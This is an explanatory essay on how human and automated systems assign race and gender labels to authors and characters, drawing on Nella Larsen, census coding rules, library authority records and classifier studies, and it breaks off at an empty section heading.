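# How automated identity labels flatten authors and characters, and what is lost

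## What it means to label authors and characters by identity

Identity labelling means sorting people or fictional characters into named groups by gender, race, sexuality, disability or another trait. Librarians do it to help readers find books and to find gaps in their collections. Scholars do it to measure who gets published and reviewed, and companies do it to decide what to sell to whom. People long did this by hand, one name at a time. Software now does a growing share of it, and processes so many names that nobody reads the biographies.

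The American novelist Nella Larsen (1891–1964) is hard to label by identity. She published two novels, *Quicksand* (1928) and *Passing* (1929), during the Harlem Renaissance, the flowering of Black literature and art in 1920s New York. Most scholars today identify her as Black, according to Richard Jean So and Edwin Roland's *Race and Distant Reading* (2020). In the 1920s, Americans commonly called her a "mulatta", a term for a woman of mixed Black and white descent that most people would now find offensive.

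Neither word fits her family well. Her father was a Black labourer from the Danish West Indies and her mother was a white domestic worker from Denmark, according to *Shadows*, The Nation's review of George Hutchinson's biography of Larsen. Her father disappeared from her life early on. Her mother then married a Scandinavian named Peter Larsen, and the girl, until then Nellie Walker, took his surname. She spent a few years of her childhood in Denmark and went back there as a young woman. After she left Chicago, the rest of the family lived as white. Her mother told the 1910 census that she had only one daughter, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

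The label "Black American novelist" preserves a good deal about Larsen. She used the category herself in *A Letter to Carl Van Vechten*, a private note that a journal printed in 2014. In it she asks a friend to support her bid for a literary award, and says that, given "the year's output of Negro Literature", she sees no reason why she shouldn't have a chance. The country also classified her this way. In *White Lies*, James Campbell describes the "one-drop rule", under which Louisiana classed people as coloured if as little as one thirty-second of their ancestry was Black. Campbell thinks the habit outlived the law, since people still tend to call a friend of mixed descent "black" at any hint of Africa. The label also did her books some good. Clark Barwick's *A History of Passing* recounts that *Passing* had been out of print for almost forty years when a publisher reissued it in 1969 in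 a series on "The American Negro".

The label leaves out most of what was particular to Larsen, including her ties to Denmark and the Caribbean. It also suggests a background she did not have. In a passage of the biography quoted by The Nation, Hutchinson observes that a child of a white immigrant family had no way into the world of the blues or the Black church. Larsen identified with her blackness, but she also met prejudice in literary Harlem, as Publishers Weekly's review of the biography notes. Hutchinson (1997) had already made the general point in *Nella Larsen and the Veil of Race* that Americans tend to treat blackness and whiteness as mutually exclusive, which leaves them with few words for a person who is Black and also, say, German or Danish.

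Later readers kept relabelling Larsen. By the end of the 1930s, Barwick reports, critics wanted "Negro" writing to keep to "Negro" themes, and she, who wrote about ambiguity and crossing over, dropped out of the surveys. The cover of a 1971 paperback labelled her a "black" writer, while the editor who introduced it found her prose rather white. By the 1990s scholars were reading *Passing* as interracial literature, and Danish scholars now claim her as a Danish-American author. None of these people needed a new fact about her ancestry to change the label, because they were sorting authors into different groups for different reasons.

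### Category schemes, labels and kinds of identity

A category scheme is the fixed list of identity groups that a system can assign. A label is the category that a system or a human coder gives to a person, character or book. Larsen is labeled Black under a scheme that allows one race per person. If the scheme allows several, as the US census has since 2000, she could be labeled both Black and white, and a count of Black-only authors would exclude her.

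Labels also differ in whose judgement they record. Self-identified identity is what people say they are, perceived identity is what others take them to be, and ascribed identity is what a record or system assigns to them. The three can differ completely. Campbell retells the story of Susie Guillory, a Louisiana woman who found out that she was African American only when she applied for a passport. The state had ascribed an identity to her that neither she nor her husband had perceived.

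Characters are even harder to label than authors, because nobody can ask them how they identify. Clare Kendry, in *Passing*, has pale skin and fair hair and is married to a white racist who doesn't know she has Black ancestry, though her childhood friend Irene does. The back cover of the first edition called the heroine "colored", the 1971 paperback gave her "an alien black soul", and the 2018 Penguin edition described her as "light-skinned". Anyone who has to record one race for Clare must decide whether to use her husband's view, Irene's, or her own, and the novel is largely about how these views differ.

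Researchers often mix the identities authors claim with those others assign to them, sometimes openly. In *White Mythologies*, So (2016) writes of authors who "identify (or are identified)" as white. The phrase fairly describes what anyone can know about several thousand novelists, many of them dead and some obscure. But the resulting total may combine authors' own statements with other people's guesses, and readers cannot tell in what proportion.

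### Misclassification and flattening

Identity labels can go wrong in two ways, and both have happened to James Baldwin in a single article. Misclassification means that a label differs from the reference it is checked against, such as the person's own answer. Flattening is the loss of distinctions, combinations or context when an identity is stored as a category, even a correct one.

So and Roland wanted to know whether a computer could tell novels by Black authors from novels by white ones, and what its mistakes would show. They took 220 American novels by each group and had a program measure word frequencies, sentence habits and features of the storytelling, such as the share of dialogue. The program then estimated the probability that each novel's author was white, and labeled the author white if the estimate was above 50%. It was right 92% of the time. It gave Baldwin's *Go Tell It on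 the Mountain* a 99.9% chance of having a Black author, but his *Giovanni's Room* an 87.4% chance of having a white one. Overall, it misclassified novels by Black authors at nearly five times the rate of novels by white authors.

Six of the program's 57 telling features were enough to explain the mistake. Baldwin used "absolutely", "very", "course", "appalled" and "might" in the way the program associated with white novelists, and he used the word "white" only 26 times, far less than other Black novelists. So and Roland warn against concluding that the book "sounds" white. The program had found a statistical boundary between two groups of books and put *Giovanni's Room* in the wrong group.

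So and Roland's own records label Baldwin "black", which nobody disputes. But Baldwin also identified as a gay man and as a writer, and they concede that one form of identity makes no sense without the others. The part left out explains the program's error. *Giovanni's Room* follows a white American in Paris who has an affair with an Italian man, and almost all its characters are white. Some critics in the 1990s thought its attention to sexuality had erased blackness from the book. More recent critics think it treats racial passing indirectly, through a hero who passes as straight. Someone who had only the one-word label couldn't follow that argument.

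Misclassification and flattening call for different remedies. With a trustworthy reference, a researcher can measure how often a tool errs and for whom, and can try to improve it. Flattening can't be measured this way, and a tool that made no mistakes would flatten just as much. Flattening can also hide errors. A reviewer in 1929 reversed the races of Larsen's parents, describing her as the daughter of a white father and a Negro mother, but a coder relying on that review would have given her the same label as a coder who had the facts right.

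Researchers can sometimes catch flattening indirectly, by measuring the variety within a category. So and Roland found that Black authors' novels varied 40% more in their use of "white" features than white authors' novels did in their use of "black" ones. They conclude that "novels by black authors" is better thought of as a collection of subgroups. They studied word habits in 440 books, so their evidence bears much more on the writing than on the writers' lives, but it does measure variety that the label conceals.

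Whether the loss is acceptable seems to depend on what the label is used for. Franco Moretti, the critic who coined the term "distant reading" for the study of literature by numbers, held that to understand a whole system "we must accept losing something". Larsen's Danish mother hardly matters to someone counting how many Black novelists a publisher signed, but a reader looking for writers who grew up between Danish and Black American life needs to know about her. The same label cannot serve both because it leaves out the fact that the second reader is searching for.

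### From a person to a percentage

Any figure about the identities of authors goes through the same stages, whether people or programs do the work:

1. Someone chooses the categories.
2. Someone finds a signal, meaning the evidence to go on: a biography, a name, a photograph, the text of a novel.
3. A coder or a program uses the signal to assign a label.
4. An analyst adds the labels up.
5. Someone stores the labels and totals, and other people reuse them.

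So and Roland used identity labels made by hand. For Black authors, they relied on the Project on the History of Black Writing at the University of Kansas, whose staff have spent twenty years tracking down every novel by an author "identified or self-identified as black", about 1,200 novels from 1880 to 2000. For white authors, they began with the twenty thousand American novels from 1950 to 2000 held by the most libraries, and obtained electronic copies of about nine thousand. Research assistants then looked up each author's race and gender. They accepted a reliable scholarly source or the author's own statement, and left out authors for whom they found neither.

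That left about 5,900 novels. The cut presumably removed authors who were not white as well as those whom nobody could place, so it is not a clean measure of coverage, the share of people to whom a method can give a usable label. But it does illustrate how requiring strong evidence tends to exclude obscure authors, since the authors easiest to document are those scholars have written about.

### Why people count

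The best-known result of such work comes from a 2020 New York Times opinion piece by So and Gus Wezerek, who found that white writers wrote over 95% of the most widely held novels that mainstream US publishers released between 1950 and 2018. For 2018 alone the share was 89%, according to The Nation's interview with So, *The History of Publishing Is a History of Racial Inequality*. About 61% of the US population identified as white in the most recent census.

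Others have repeated the figure, sometimes with looser wording. *Algorithms in the Stacks* (Walsh, Rey and colleagues, 2025), a study of public libraries, keeps the limit to widely held titles from mainstream publishers. *Reading Between the Lines*, PEN America's report on race in publishing, gives the figure as 95% of "American fiction books". The difference matters because small presses such as Grove and Graywolf, which stress diversity, look very different from the big houses, according to what So told The Nation.

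So argues for counting because impressions had misled even professors. Literature anthologies, a rough guide to what universities teach, went from 89% white to 60%, and Toni Morrison was famous, so professors could reasonably think that publishing had changed too. Yet white authors wrote 97% of the novels that Random House published between 1950 and 2000. So also thinks that theories of cultural domination, though useful, treat a 1% share and a 49% share alike, while counting lets scholars distinguish them and follow changes over time. In a later study by So and Dan Sinykin, which Erin Somers reported in *Study Finds Uptick in Publishing Diversity* (2024), novels by nonwhite authors rose from 9% to 16% of the output of four large publishers between 2019 and 2023, and those by Black authors rose from 4% to 9%.

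So and Roland set out the objections themselves. Measuring race has a long and ugly history that includes eugenics. Scholars of race mostly hold that it is a social construction whose meaning changes with time and place, and a program that attaches features to "black" and "white" may make the categories look more fixed than they are. So and Roland respond by adopting the categories provisionally and using the program's failures to test them. This is a good answer for two scholars who go back and reread Baldwin, but a much weaker one for an organisation that accepts the labels without checking them.

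Wrong labels also matter more for small groups. A finding of 95% would change little after a fair number of mistakes. But suppose Black writers wrote 40 of 1,000 novels and white writers wrote 910, and a coder marks the Black writers of ten novels as white. The count of novels by white writers rises by about 1%, while the count by Black writers falls by a quarter.

### Who labels now

Libraries are the oldest labellers. Walsh and colleagues explain that most libraries get their catalogue records from book suppliers or central services, and local cataloguers then decide what to keep or change. Since 2021 the large suppliers have also sold automated diversity audits, which count a library's books by identity or theme. Walsh and colleagues found that many librarians value the time the audits save, but that the audits often "flatten complex identities into standardized categories".

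Scholars of publishing, such as So, label novelists by identity. Scholars of science do the same with researchers, usually using software that guesses gender and race from names, because publication records rarely include either. Companies and political campaigns use the same software on customers and donors, and online advertisers use programs that link people's racial identity to the words they write.

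Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 authors of social science articles and compared such guesses with their answers. As the researchers explain in *What's in a Name?*, a short account of the project, they originally wanted to study who writes science. Software could have guessed gender and race at almost no cost, but they had to ask about traits such as sexuality, disability and class background.

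## How the list of categories is drawn up

Every identity label comes from a list written beforehand. The list's writer decides which traits to record, how finely to divide each one, whether a person may have several labels for the same trait, and what to do with people who fit nowhere. Walsh and colleagues describe how librarians who audit their shelves by hand typically start by drawing up such a list. Companies that sell automated audits use their own, and census offices draw up lists for whole populations.

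The choice of traits already leaves people out. The US census has asked about race since 1790 and about Hispanic origin since 1970, according to the Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021). It has never asked directly about sexual orientation. In 2020 it did ask couples living together whether they were "opposite-sex" or "same-sex", according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), so the results identify gay men who lived with a partner but not those who lived alone. A scheme that counts each trait separately also doesn't record which traits occur together in the same person.

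Small details of wording also change the answers. The 2000 census form gave no examples beside the "Other Spanish/Hispanic/Latino" box. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reports users' concern that people therefore wrote generic answers, such as "Spanish", so the census undercounted particular groups.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe an ideal classification scheme as one that follows a consistent principle, has no overlapping categories, and has a place for everything. They found no working scheme that met all three conditions. Designers usually make a place for everything by adding a residual category, such as "other", "unclear" or "not elsewhere classified". The people in it may have nothing in common except that the designers did not provide for them. On the US census, this category is "some other race". According to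 the Funders' Committee for Civic Participation, officials intended it as a "small, residual" box, but it is now the country's second-largest racial category.

Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on a person whose life and official category pull in different directions. Their main case is apartheid South Africa, where from 1950 the law assigned everyone a race, which determined where they could live and which schools they could attend. Sandra Laing was born to white parents but had darker skin than they did. In 1966, when she was ten, her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as Coloured. Her parents fought the decision, and officials later reclassified her as white. A label affects a novelist much less, but it can still cause torque, as Larsen found when critics dropped her from their surveys.

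Institutions accept these drawbacks because they find it hard to act on people they cannot sort. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how easily a state can identify and sort its people. To tax, conscript or help people, officials need standard facts about them, and they sometimes change people's lives to get those facts. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue, partly to make tax records easier to keep. The Week's *Should the census really ask about race and sexuality?* applies Scott's idea to the first American census, in which officials had to separate white people, enslaved people and "other free persons" because the Constitution counted only three-fifths of the enslaved population. A library buyer has kinder motives, but also cannot consider a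 separate biography for each of fifty thousand books.

### The US federal categories

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, sets the race and ethnicity categories for federal statistics in Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The categories are meant to make data comparable, so that a health survey and a census sort people the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces three versions of the directive.

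| Version | Racial groups | Hispanic or Latino | Several answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Separate, as an ethnicity | No |
| 1997 | American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian; Black or African American; Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander; White | Separate, as an ethnicity | Yes |
| 2024 | The 1997 groups, plus Middle Eastern or North African | One of seven groups in a single question | Yes |

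OMB also changed whose judgement counts. In 1977 it told agencies to put a person of mixed background in the category closest to "the individual's recognition in his community", which is perceived identity. In 1997 it made self-identification the preferred method.

*The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) traces the option to mark more than one race to a political bargain. In the 1990s a movement of a few thousand people, led mostly by white women married to Black men, asked for a multiracial category. Civil rights groups feared that it would draw people away from the existing groups and weaken the enforcement of civil rights law. Officials let people mark more than one race but, for legal purposes, counted anyone who marked white and a minority group as belonging to the minority group. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Census Bureau, recalled "scattered grumbling" that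 this echoed the one-drop rule.

In 1977 OMB warned against reading its categories as "scientific or anthropological", and *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, also from OMB, calls them "socio-political constructs".

The 2024 revision was mainly an attempt to reduce the number of people who chose "some other race". The 1997 standards did not treat Hispanic identity as a race, so many Latinos found no race option that suited them and chose that one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Census Bureau tested a single question combining race and ethnicity around 2010 and found that people were more likely to answer it. In the Federal Register (2024), OMB also told agencies to collect more detail than the seven groups, unless they could show that the benefit did not justify the burden or the risk to privacy.

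The new Middle Eastern or North African category ended the practice of automatically counting people from those regions as white, but it does not settle who belongs to it. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) puts the population at 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on whether one goes by ancestry, race or other characteristics. The combined question may also leave some people's race unrecorded. Some researchers and Afro-Latino advocates worry that a Black Dominican will tick only "Hispanic or Latino", although the instructions invite people to tick every box that applies. The Funders' Committee finds the Census Bureau's tests reassuring on this point.

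The revision may never reach the census. Agencies have until 2029 to comply (March, according to the Congressional Research Service; September, according to Michigan Public), and some have already changed their surveys. But according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), the Census Bureau announced in May 2026 that its largest survey, the American Community Survey, would keep the 1997 standards in 2027. In September the bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census, starting in 2030. The public had until October 13 to comment. The administration must send Congress its list of question topics by April 2027, and Congress has the final say.

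### How the 2020 census coded written answers

A fixed list still needs rules for people who answer in their own words. In 2020 the Census Bureau invited people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins as well, which it had not done before. It then processed the answers in four steps:

1. It captured the first 200 characters of what a person wrote, up from 30 in 2010.
2. Coders gave each written line up to six codes, up from two.
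3. They took the codes from a single list, in which each origin belonged to one of the major groups.
4. If an origin belonged to a group that the person had not ticked, the bureau added that group to the person's race.

The first two changes reduced flattening. In one of the bureau's examples, a person answered "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American". The 2010 rules cut the text off after "PO", so the bureau never coded the Portuguese or African American part. In another, a person wrote "Cuban", "Thai" and "Filipino" under race. The 2010 rules put race groups first and dropped "Cuban", so the bureau classified the person as Asian. In 2020 it classified the same person as Asian and "some other race", the residual category where it files Hispanic answers to the race question.

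Starr and Pao object to the fourth step. The bureau counted a person who ticked only "White" and wrote "Argentina" as white and "some other race". A person who ticked only "Black" and wrote "Dominican Republic" also became multiracial, and a white South African could become white and Black. By the same logic, if Larsen had ticked only "Black" and written "Danish", the bureau would have counted her as Black and white, which fairly describes her parents but would not have been her answer.

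Starr and Pao think the "multiracial boom" that newspapers reported was largely a statistical illusion. The official multiracial share of the population rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, but the American Community Survey, still using the old method, had put it at 3.4% in 2019. The increase was also steepest among older people, at almost 700% for those aged 65 and over, and much smaller among the young. If mixed marriages or a new openness about mixed descent had caused it, one would expect a steeper increase among the young, as happened between 2000 and 2010. The number of Hispanics classed as multiracial rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million.

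The bureau has not published what the totals would have been under the old rules, so Starr and Pao compared the 2019 and 2021 rounds of the American Community Survey, before and after it adopted the new method. They used people's answers to a separate ancestry question as a stand-in for what they wrote under race. Between the two rounds, the number of Hispanics classed as white alone fell by about two thirds, while the number classed as white and "some other race" grew roughly eightfold. The ancestry answers cannot show what any one person wrote under race, but it is hard to think of a change in the population that would cause such large shifts in two years.

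In a statement to the Associated Press, carried by Newsday, the bureau said that better questions and tabulation had produced the increase, and that millions more people had given multiple responses to the race question than in 2010. This doesn't answer the objection, since the dispute is about whether a written origin is a response about race at all. Starr and Pao say it is not, because people may write down a distant ancestor who plays no part in how they see themselves. *Leadership Conference Comments on the Proposed Race/Ethnicity Code List for the ACS* attributes part of the increase to real diversity and part to the new format and coding rules.

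The bureau recorded more of what people wrote, then used the extra detail to override the box they had ticked. If people's own choice of race is taken as correct, the new rules reduced flattening but increased misclassification.

Researchers often compare the share of novels by white authors with the white share of the population, which depends on how the census codes race. That share was roughly 61% in the last census and about 72% in 2010, under older rules. Some of the fall is real, but a good part of it comes from recoding Hispanics who had called themselves white. The gap in publishing is very large either way, but a publisher whose list is 70% white would look slightly more diverse than the country under the older rules and clearly less diverse under the newer ones.

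### Measuring what a merger loses

Information theory offers a way to measure what disappears when someone merges categories. Pick a book at random and let X be its author's group. If group *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the books, the entropy of X is

H(X) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

in units called bits. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that a sensible questioner needs, on average, to find out the group.

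Suppose a library has 100 books by Native American authors: 40 Cherokee, 30 Navajo, 20 Ojibwe and 10 Choctaw. The entropy of this distribution is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332, or about 1.85 bits, so identifying the nation of a randomly chosen book's author takes at least 1.85 yes-or-no questions on average. Asking "Cherokee?", then "Navajo?", then "Ojibwe?" takes an average of 1.9.

Let *g* be a rule that merges groups. The loss is H(X) − H(*g*(X)), the entropy before the merger minus the entropy after it. If *g* labels all four nations "Indigenous", every book has the same label, so the entropy falls to 0 and the loss is all 1.85 bits. If *g* merges only the Ojibwe and Choctaw books into "other Native", the shares become 40, 30 and 30 percent, the entropy is 1.57 bits, and the loss is 0.28 bits.

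Merging categories loses detail that no later analysis of the merged data can recover. If a hundred authors in a library share one label, any calculation on those labels gives the same result whether forty of them are Cherokee or none are. Recovering the detail means looking up the authors again. The alternative is to store the detailed categories and merge them only for publication. For example, when a person answers the Hispanic question with "Black", "Colombian" and "Peruvian", the Census Bureau publishes one label, Hispanic, but keeps all three codes for its own research.

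Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it doesn't reflect their history or how they relate to each other. The 100 books would still have an entropy of 1.85 bits if the four groups were authors with brown, black, grey and red hair. A category joining the Cherokee and the Choctaw would have some shared history, since the US government drove both from their lands in the Southeast in the 1830s. But joining the Cherokee to any other group of ten books would lower the entropy by exactly as much.

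It also makes the measured loss small when small groups are merged. If the same 100 books were in a library of 1,000, with the other 900 by white authors, merging the four nations would lose only 0.18 bits per book, because it would affect one book in ten. Dividing the white authors into two equal groups, by region for example, would add 0.9 bits per book. A designer trying to keep as many bits as possible with a limited number of categories would subdivide the white authors and merge the Native ones. Few librarians would want that scheme, and to explain why, they would have to say which distinctions matter and to whom.

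Entropy also does not distinguish true variety from error. A split between multiracial people and everyone else has 0.21 bits when the multiracial share is 3.4% and 0.48 bits when it is 10.2%. By this measure, the 2020 census was more than twice as informative about that split, whether or not Starr and Pao are right. Entropy is useful for comparing two versions of one list when the underlying labels are sound.

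### Whether to sort by race at all

Much of the argument so far has been about which lists are better or worse. Some critics object to any list of racial categories, for different reasons.

Defenders of the lists say that nobody can find discrimination without them. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* reports that the rate of overdose deaths in the United States fell by 4% in 2023, but almost all of the improvement was among white adults, while the rate among Black adults rose to about 49 per 100,000. Without race data, the drop would have looked like progress for everyone. So's count of Random House's novels is the same kind of evidence. Lin (2026), in *Race-Conscious Data*, makes the legal case that suppressing such information makes racial harms harder to redress.

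Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, accept the purpose but criticise the method. Software researchers usually treat race as an attribute a person has, like height. Hanna and colleagues see it as a relation, produced by laws, institutions and the way groups treat one another. What it meant for Larsen to be Black depended on which country she was in and who was looking at her. An analyst who has only a column of race labels may attribute unequal results to people's race instead of to what others did to them.

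Hanna and colleagues suggest that researchers ask which aspect of race matters for their question, such as self-identification, appearance to others or ancestry. If a researcher suspects that editors reject manuscripts because of the author's name, the relevant fact is how editors perceive the author. If the question is whose experience gets into print, self-identification is a better guide. Researchers who count authors by race can reply that using a category does not commit them to any theory of what race is, and that a persistent gap between groups is often the first sign of the relation that Hanna and colleagues care about. Both points seem right. In practice, the suggestion is hard to follow because most data on authors record at most one kind of identity, often with no indication of which.

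Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argue in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* (2019) that institutions that ignore race leave racial inequality unmeasured, while those that record it reinforce the categories that created the inequality. They propose measuring segregation instead. Without needing anyone's race, a program would use data on where people live or whom they deal with to find the clusters into which society has separated them, then check whether a system treats those clusters fairly. In publishing, this could mean grouping writers by the agents, magazines and writing programmes they have in common and checking which groups get contracts.

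The proposal is attractive because the groups would change as society changed and nobody would carry a permanent label. But a Black novelist who went to a prestigious university and has a well-connected agent would be placed in a mostly white cluster, and could still meet an editor who thinks one Black novel a season is enough. The program would miss that discrimination. It also needs detailed data on people's connections, which many would find more intrusive than a tick box, and anyone checking whether the clusters had captured racial segregation would need to know people's race. The proposal makes more sense as a supplement to racial categories than as a replacement for them.

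Others want institutions to stop sorting by race altogether. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposes dropping the race question and says the count "should be colorblind" because its constitutional purpose is only to divide seats in Congress among the states. *Race, Race, Go Away* (Starr, 2026) reports that the administration also calls racial categories "arbitrary" and says they "promote stereotyping". According to Talking Points Memo, the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, adds that racial targets and racially drawn voting districts depend on an official list of races. The objection has some force, since OMB itself says its categories are not scientific, and South Africa used racial categories to enforce apartheid.

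Starr, the sociologist who criticised the 2020 coding, replies that the administration is demanding extensive racial data from colleges to find what it regards as unfair preferences for minorities. The administration, too, needs the categories when it suspects discrimination. Its defenders could say that colleges must report only because they still sort applicants by race, and could stop once they no longer did, but outsiders would need the same data to confirm that a college had stopped sorting.

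Many other figures get their denominators from the census. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports Starr's warning that birth, death and disease rates for each group depend on it, as do the benchmarks that most sample surveys use. Without the race question, the comparison between novelists and the population would lose its denominator too. If fewer institutions ask people about their race, those that still want to know may use software to guess it, replacing self-identified labels with ascribed ones.

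Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers from a leading conference on fairness in computing, published from 2018 to 2020. Few papers described how their categories were chosen, and fewer justified the choice. In some, the notion of race changed partway through an analysis. The categories often resembled those in American law, but the habits of computer science shaped them just as much.

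*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in a huge collection of web images as Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian or White, with "unclear" for the rest. It is more open than most papers about the weakness of its list, calling the mixture of race and ethnicity "inherently inconsistent" and explaining that it was adopted to match earlier datasets. Matching makes datasets comparable, which is also OMB's aim, but it carries old boundaries into new data. When two people used the scheme to label 648 of the images, their agreement was 0.654 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, boundaries that OMB redrew in 2024.

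## How catalogues and researchers record identity by hand

In libraries, cataloguers decided which identity categories each author belonged in. Software now reuses their decisions in bulk, either by copying the labels or by learning from them how to label new books, so an automated label may be wrong because of a choice a cataloguer made decades ago.

### The gender field in library records

An authority record is a library's standard record for an author. As Thompson explains in *More Than a Name* (2016), its original purpose was to fix one form of each author's name for every catalogue to use. It can also list other names, so a reader who searches for "Nellie Walker" could find Nella Larsen.

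New cataloguing rules, called Resource Description and Access (RDA), then turned the record into a description of the person as well. The Library of Congress began using them in March 2013. Rule 9.7 asked cataloguers to record an author's gender, defined as the gender with which the person identifies. They could write "female", "male" or "not known", or another term if none of these fitted.

RDA asked cataloguers to record the gender a person identified with. *What's Gender Got to Do With It?* (Billey, Drabinski and Roberto, 2014) describes how the Library of Congress narrowed this rule by allowing cataloguers only the three listed terms. One of the Library's trainers summed up the field with the question "what's your physical equipment?" and explained how to make a "safe assumption" from a name and a biography. The training therefore taught cataloguers to record an ascribed gender instead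 of a self-identified one.

Some labels were wrong. The authority record for the hip-hop artist Big Freedia gave the gender as "female", although the artist had told an interviewer in 2011 that he was a gay man who answered to "he" or "she". Others were correct but unwelcome. One of the three librarians catalogued a book with its author sitting alongside. The author, a woman whose name most people would read as female, asked the librarian to leave out her gender because it had nothing to do with her work.

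Billey and colleagues don't think a longer list of terms would solve the problem, because any fixed entry flattens people whose gender depends on the setting or changes back and forth. RDA let cataloguers add start and end dates, and a training session used the record of Chaz Bono, a transgender writer and activist, to show how. Billey and colleagues object that a pair of dates suits the cataloguer better than it describes Bono's life.

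They concede that without gender in the records, readers couldn't search a catalogue for recent American novels by women. They reply that readers already can't search by ethnicity, because RDA never asked for it. They add that an authority file exists to tell authors apart, and it had only one Chaz Bono, so his gender wasn't needed for that. But the comparison with ethnicity also weakens their case. Because library records don't hold authors' race, So and Roland needed research assistants to look up novelists one at a time.

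Thompson examined the authority records of 60 authors who publicly identify as trans. Thirty-nine of the records identified the author as trans, 36 of them in the note where cataloguers cite their sources, sometimes with details of surgery. Only nine records had a gender field, partly because most predated RDA. All 60 authors had already come out, so the records did not expose a secret, but nearly half of the disclosures in the notes cited a source other than the author, such as a publisher or Wikipedia.

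### The reversal

The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) is a network of libraries that create shared records. NISO's *Gender identification and cataloging practice* (2022) reports that in 2016 a PCC task group proposed better terms for the gender field and told cataloguers to record what was readily and publicly available. In April 2022 the group instead advised them to stop recording gender and to delete existing entries.

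About 1.3 million records had the field, according to Dantchenko and Levy's *New Guidance on Gender-Sensitive Cataloging from the PCC Task Group on Gender* (2025). The bulk deletion began in August 2023, but system problems stopped it after three weeks, with only 28,000 records edited. A cyberattack on the British Library then delayed it further. The PCC (2025) reported that the field was gone from every record by August 2025, and the system now rejects any new record that contains it. OCLC, the library cooperative that hosts the records, keeps the old entries indefinitely in a file of superseded versions.

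The PCC also wants cataloguers to leave gender out of other parts of the record, writing "Composers" instead of "Women composers", and "Singer" or "Soprano" instead of "Boy soprano". The task group argues that such labels can never be complete and that somebody has to guess at them. Both points are true, but a partial list of women composers is still useful to someone looking for them. The harm to people who never agreed to the label is a stronger reason to remove it.

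The same priority applies to names, so an author who has published under two names can ask for two unlinked records. A reader who knows only one name may then miss the books published under the other, which is the problem authority records originally solved.

### Gender in Wikidata

Researchers who still want gender labels can get them from Wikidata, a free database that began in late 2012. Baker and Mahal (2024), in *I have always found the whole area a minefield*, describe it as a central node in today's knowledge infrastructure and say that both people and machines read and edit it. According to *Wikidata and authority files* (2026), many digital humanities projects now use it in place of a library's authority file.

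Wikidata records gender in a single property called "sex or gender". It allows more values than the Library of Congress did, including "non-binary" and "trans woman", and an item can hold several values with dates and sources. But an editor who records a novelist as "trans woman" leaves her out of a simple search for "female". Some volunteers recommend recording transgender status separately from gender, but the PCC notes that Wikidata had no property for transgender status as of November 2024.

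Wikidata flags its gender property as a possible privacy violation, and editors are supposed to fill it in only when the person's gender is widely known or the person has stated it openly. But nobody enforces this rule, and many edits come in bulk, so no one may have looked at a given person's entry. Many statements come from Wikipedia articles that cite no source. The librarians stopped recording gender because careful people kept getting it wrong, and researchers who still need it now rely on Wikidata, which has fewer checks.

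### What Ekstrand and Kluver could measure

The best-known attempt to use library gender labels on a large scale came before the reversal. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, asked whether book recommendation programs favour books by men. They matched the books in millions of reader ratings to catalogue records, then matched each book's first-listed author to the Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), which pools authority records from libraries around the world. The catalogue and VIAF records shared no identifier, so they matched authors by name. Where several authors had the same name and the records disagreed about gender, Ekstrand and Kluver labelled the book "ambiguous".

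| Source of the books | Books with a gender label | Women's share of labeled books | Women's share of readers' ratings and other actions on labeled books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress | 52.8% | 22.7% | – |
| Amazon | 28.8% | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| BookCrossing | 57.9% | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Goodreads | 35.1% | 37.7% | 48.2% |

Coverage is the main weakness. For about a quarter of the Library of Congress's books, Ekstrand and Kluver found the author in VIAF but no gender. They say they do not know whether these unlabeled authors are more often men or women. If every label is right and every unlabeled author is a man or a woman, women's share of the books with a listed author could be anywhere from 14% (if all the unlabeled authors are men) to 52% (if all are women). Neither extreme is likely, but the figure of 22.7% describes only the authors whose gender some library had recorded.

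The library format allowed any term for gender, but VIAF's records had only "male", "female" and "unknown". Ekstrand and Kluver point out that people of other genders are therefore either missing or recorded with the wrong gender. In the notes to their software, *Bookdata tools*, they add that VIAF's gender data is incorrect in a number of cases. They still preferred it to guessing gender from names or faces, which they consider reductive and prone to reinforcing stereotypes.

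The researchers could compare readers with the programs that recommended books to them. Most of the programs that learned from what people had read, and ignored the scores they gave, passed on much of each reader's own pattern, so people who read more women got more women recommended. Forcing an equal balance of male and female authors usually made the recommendations only a few percent less accurate. The balancing program let through any book whose author had no gender label, because such a book could not affect the balance, so a woman without a label did not count toward the women's share.

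### How a book gets its subject headings

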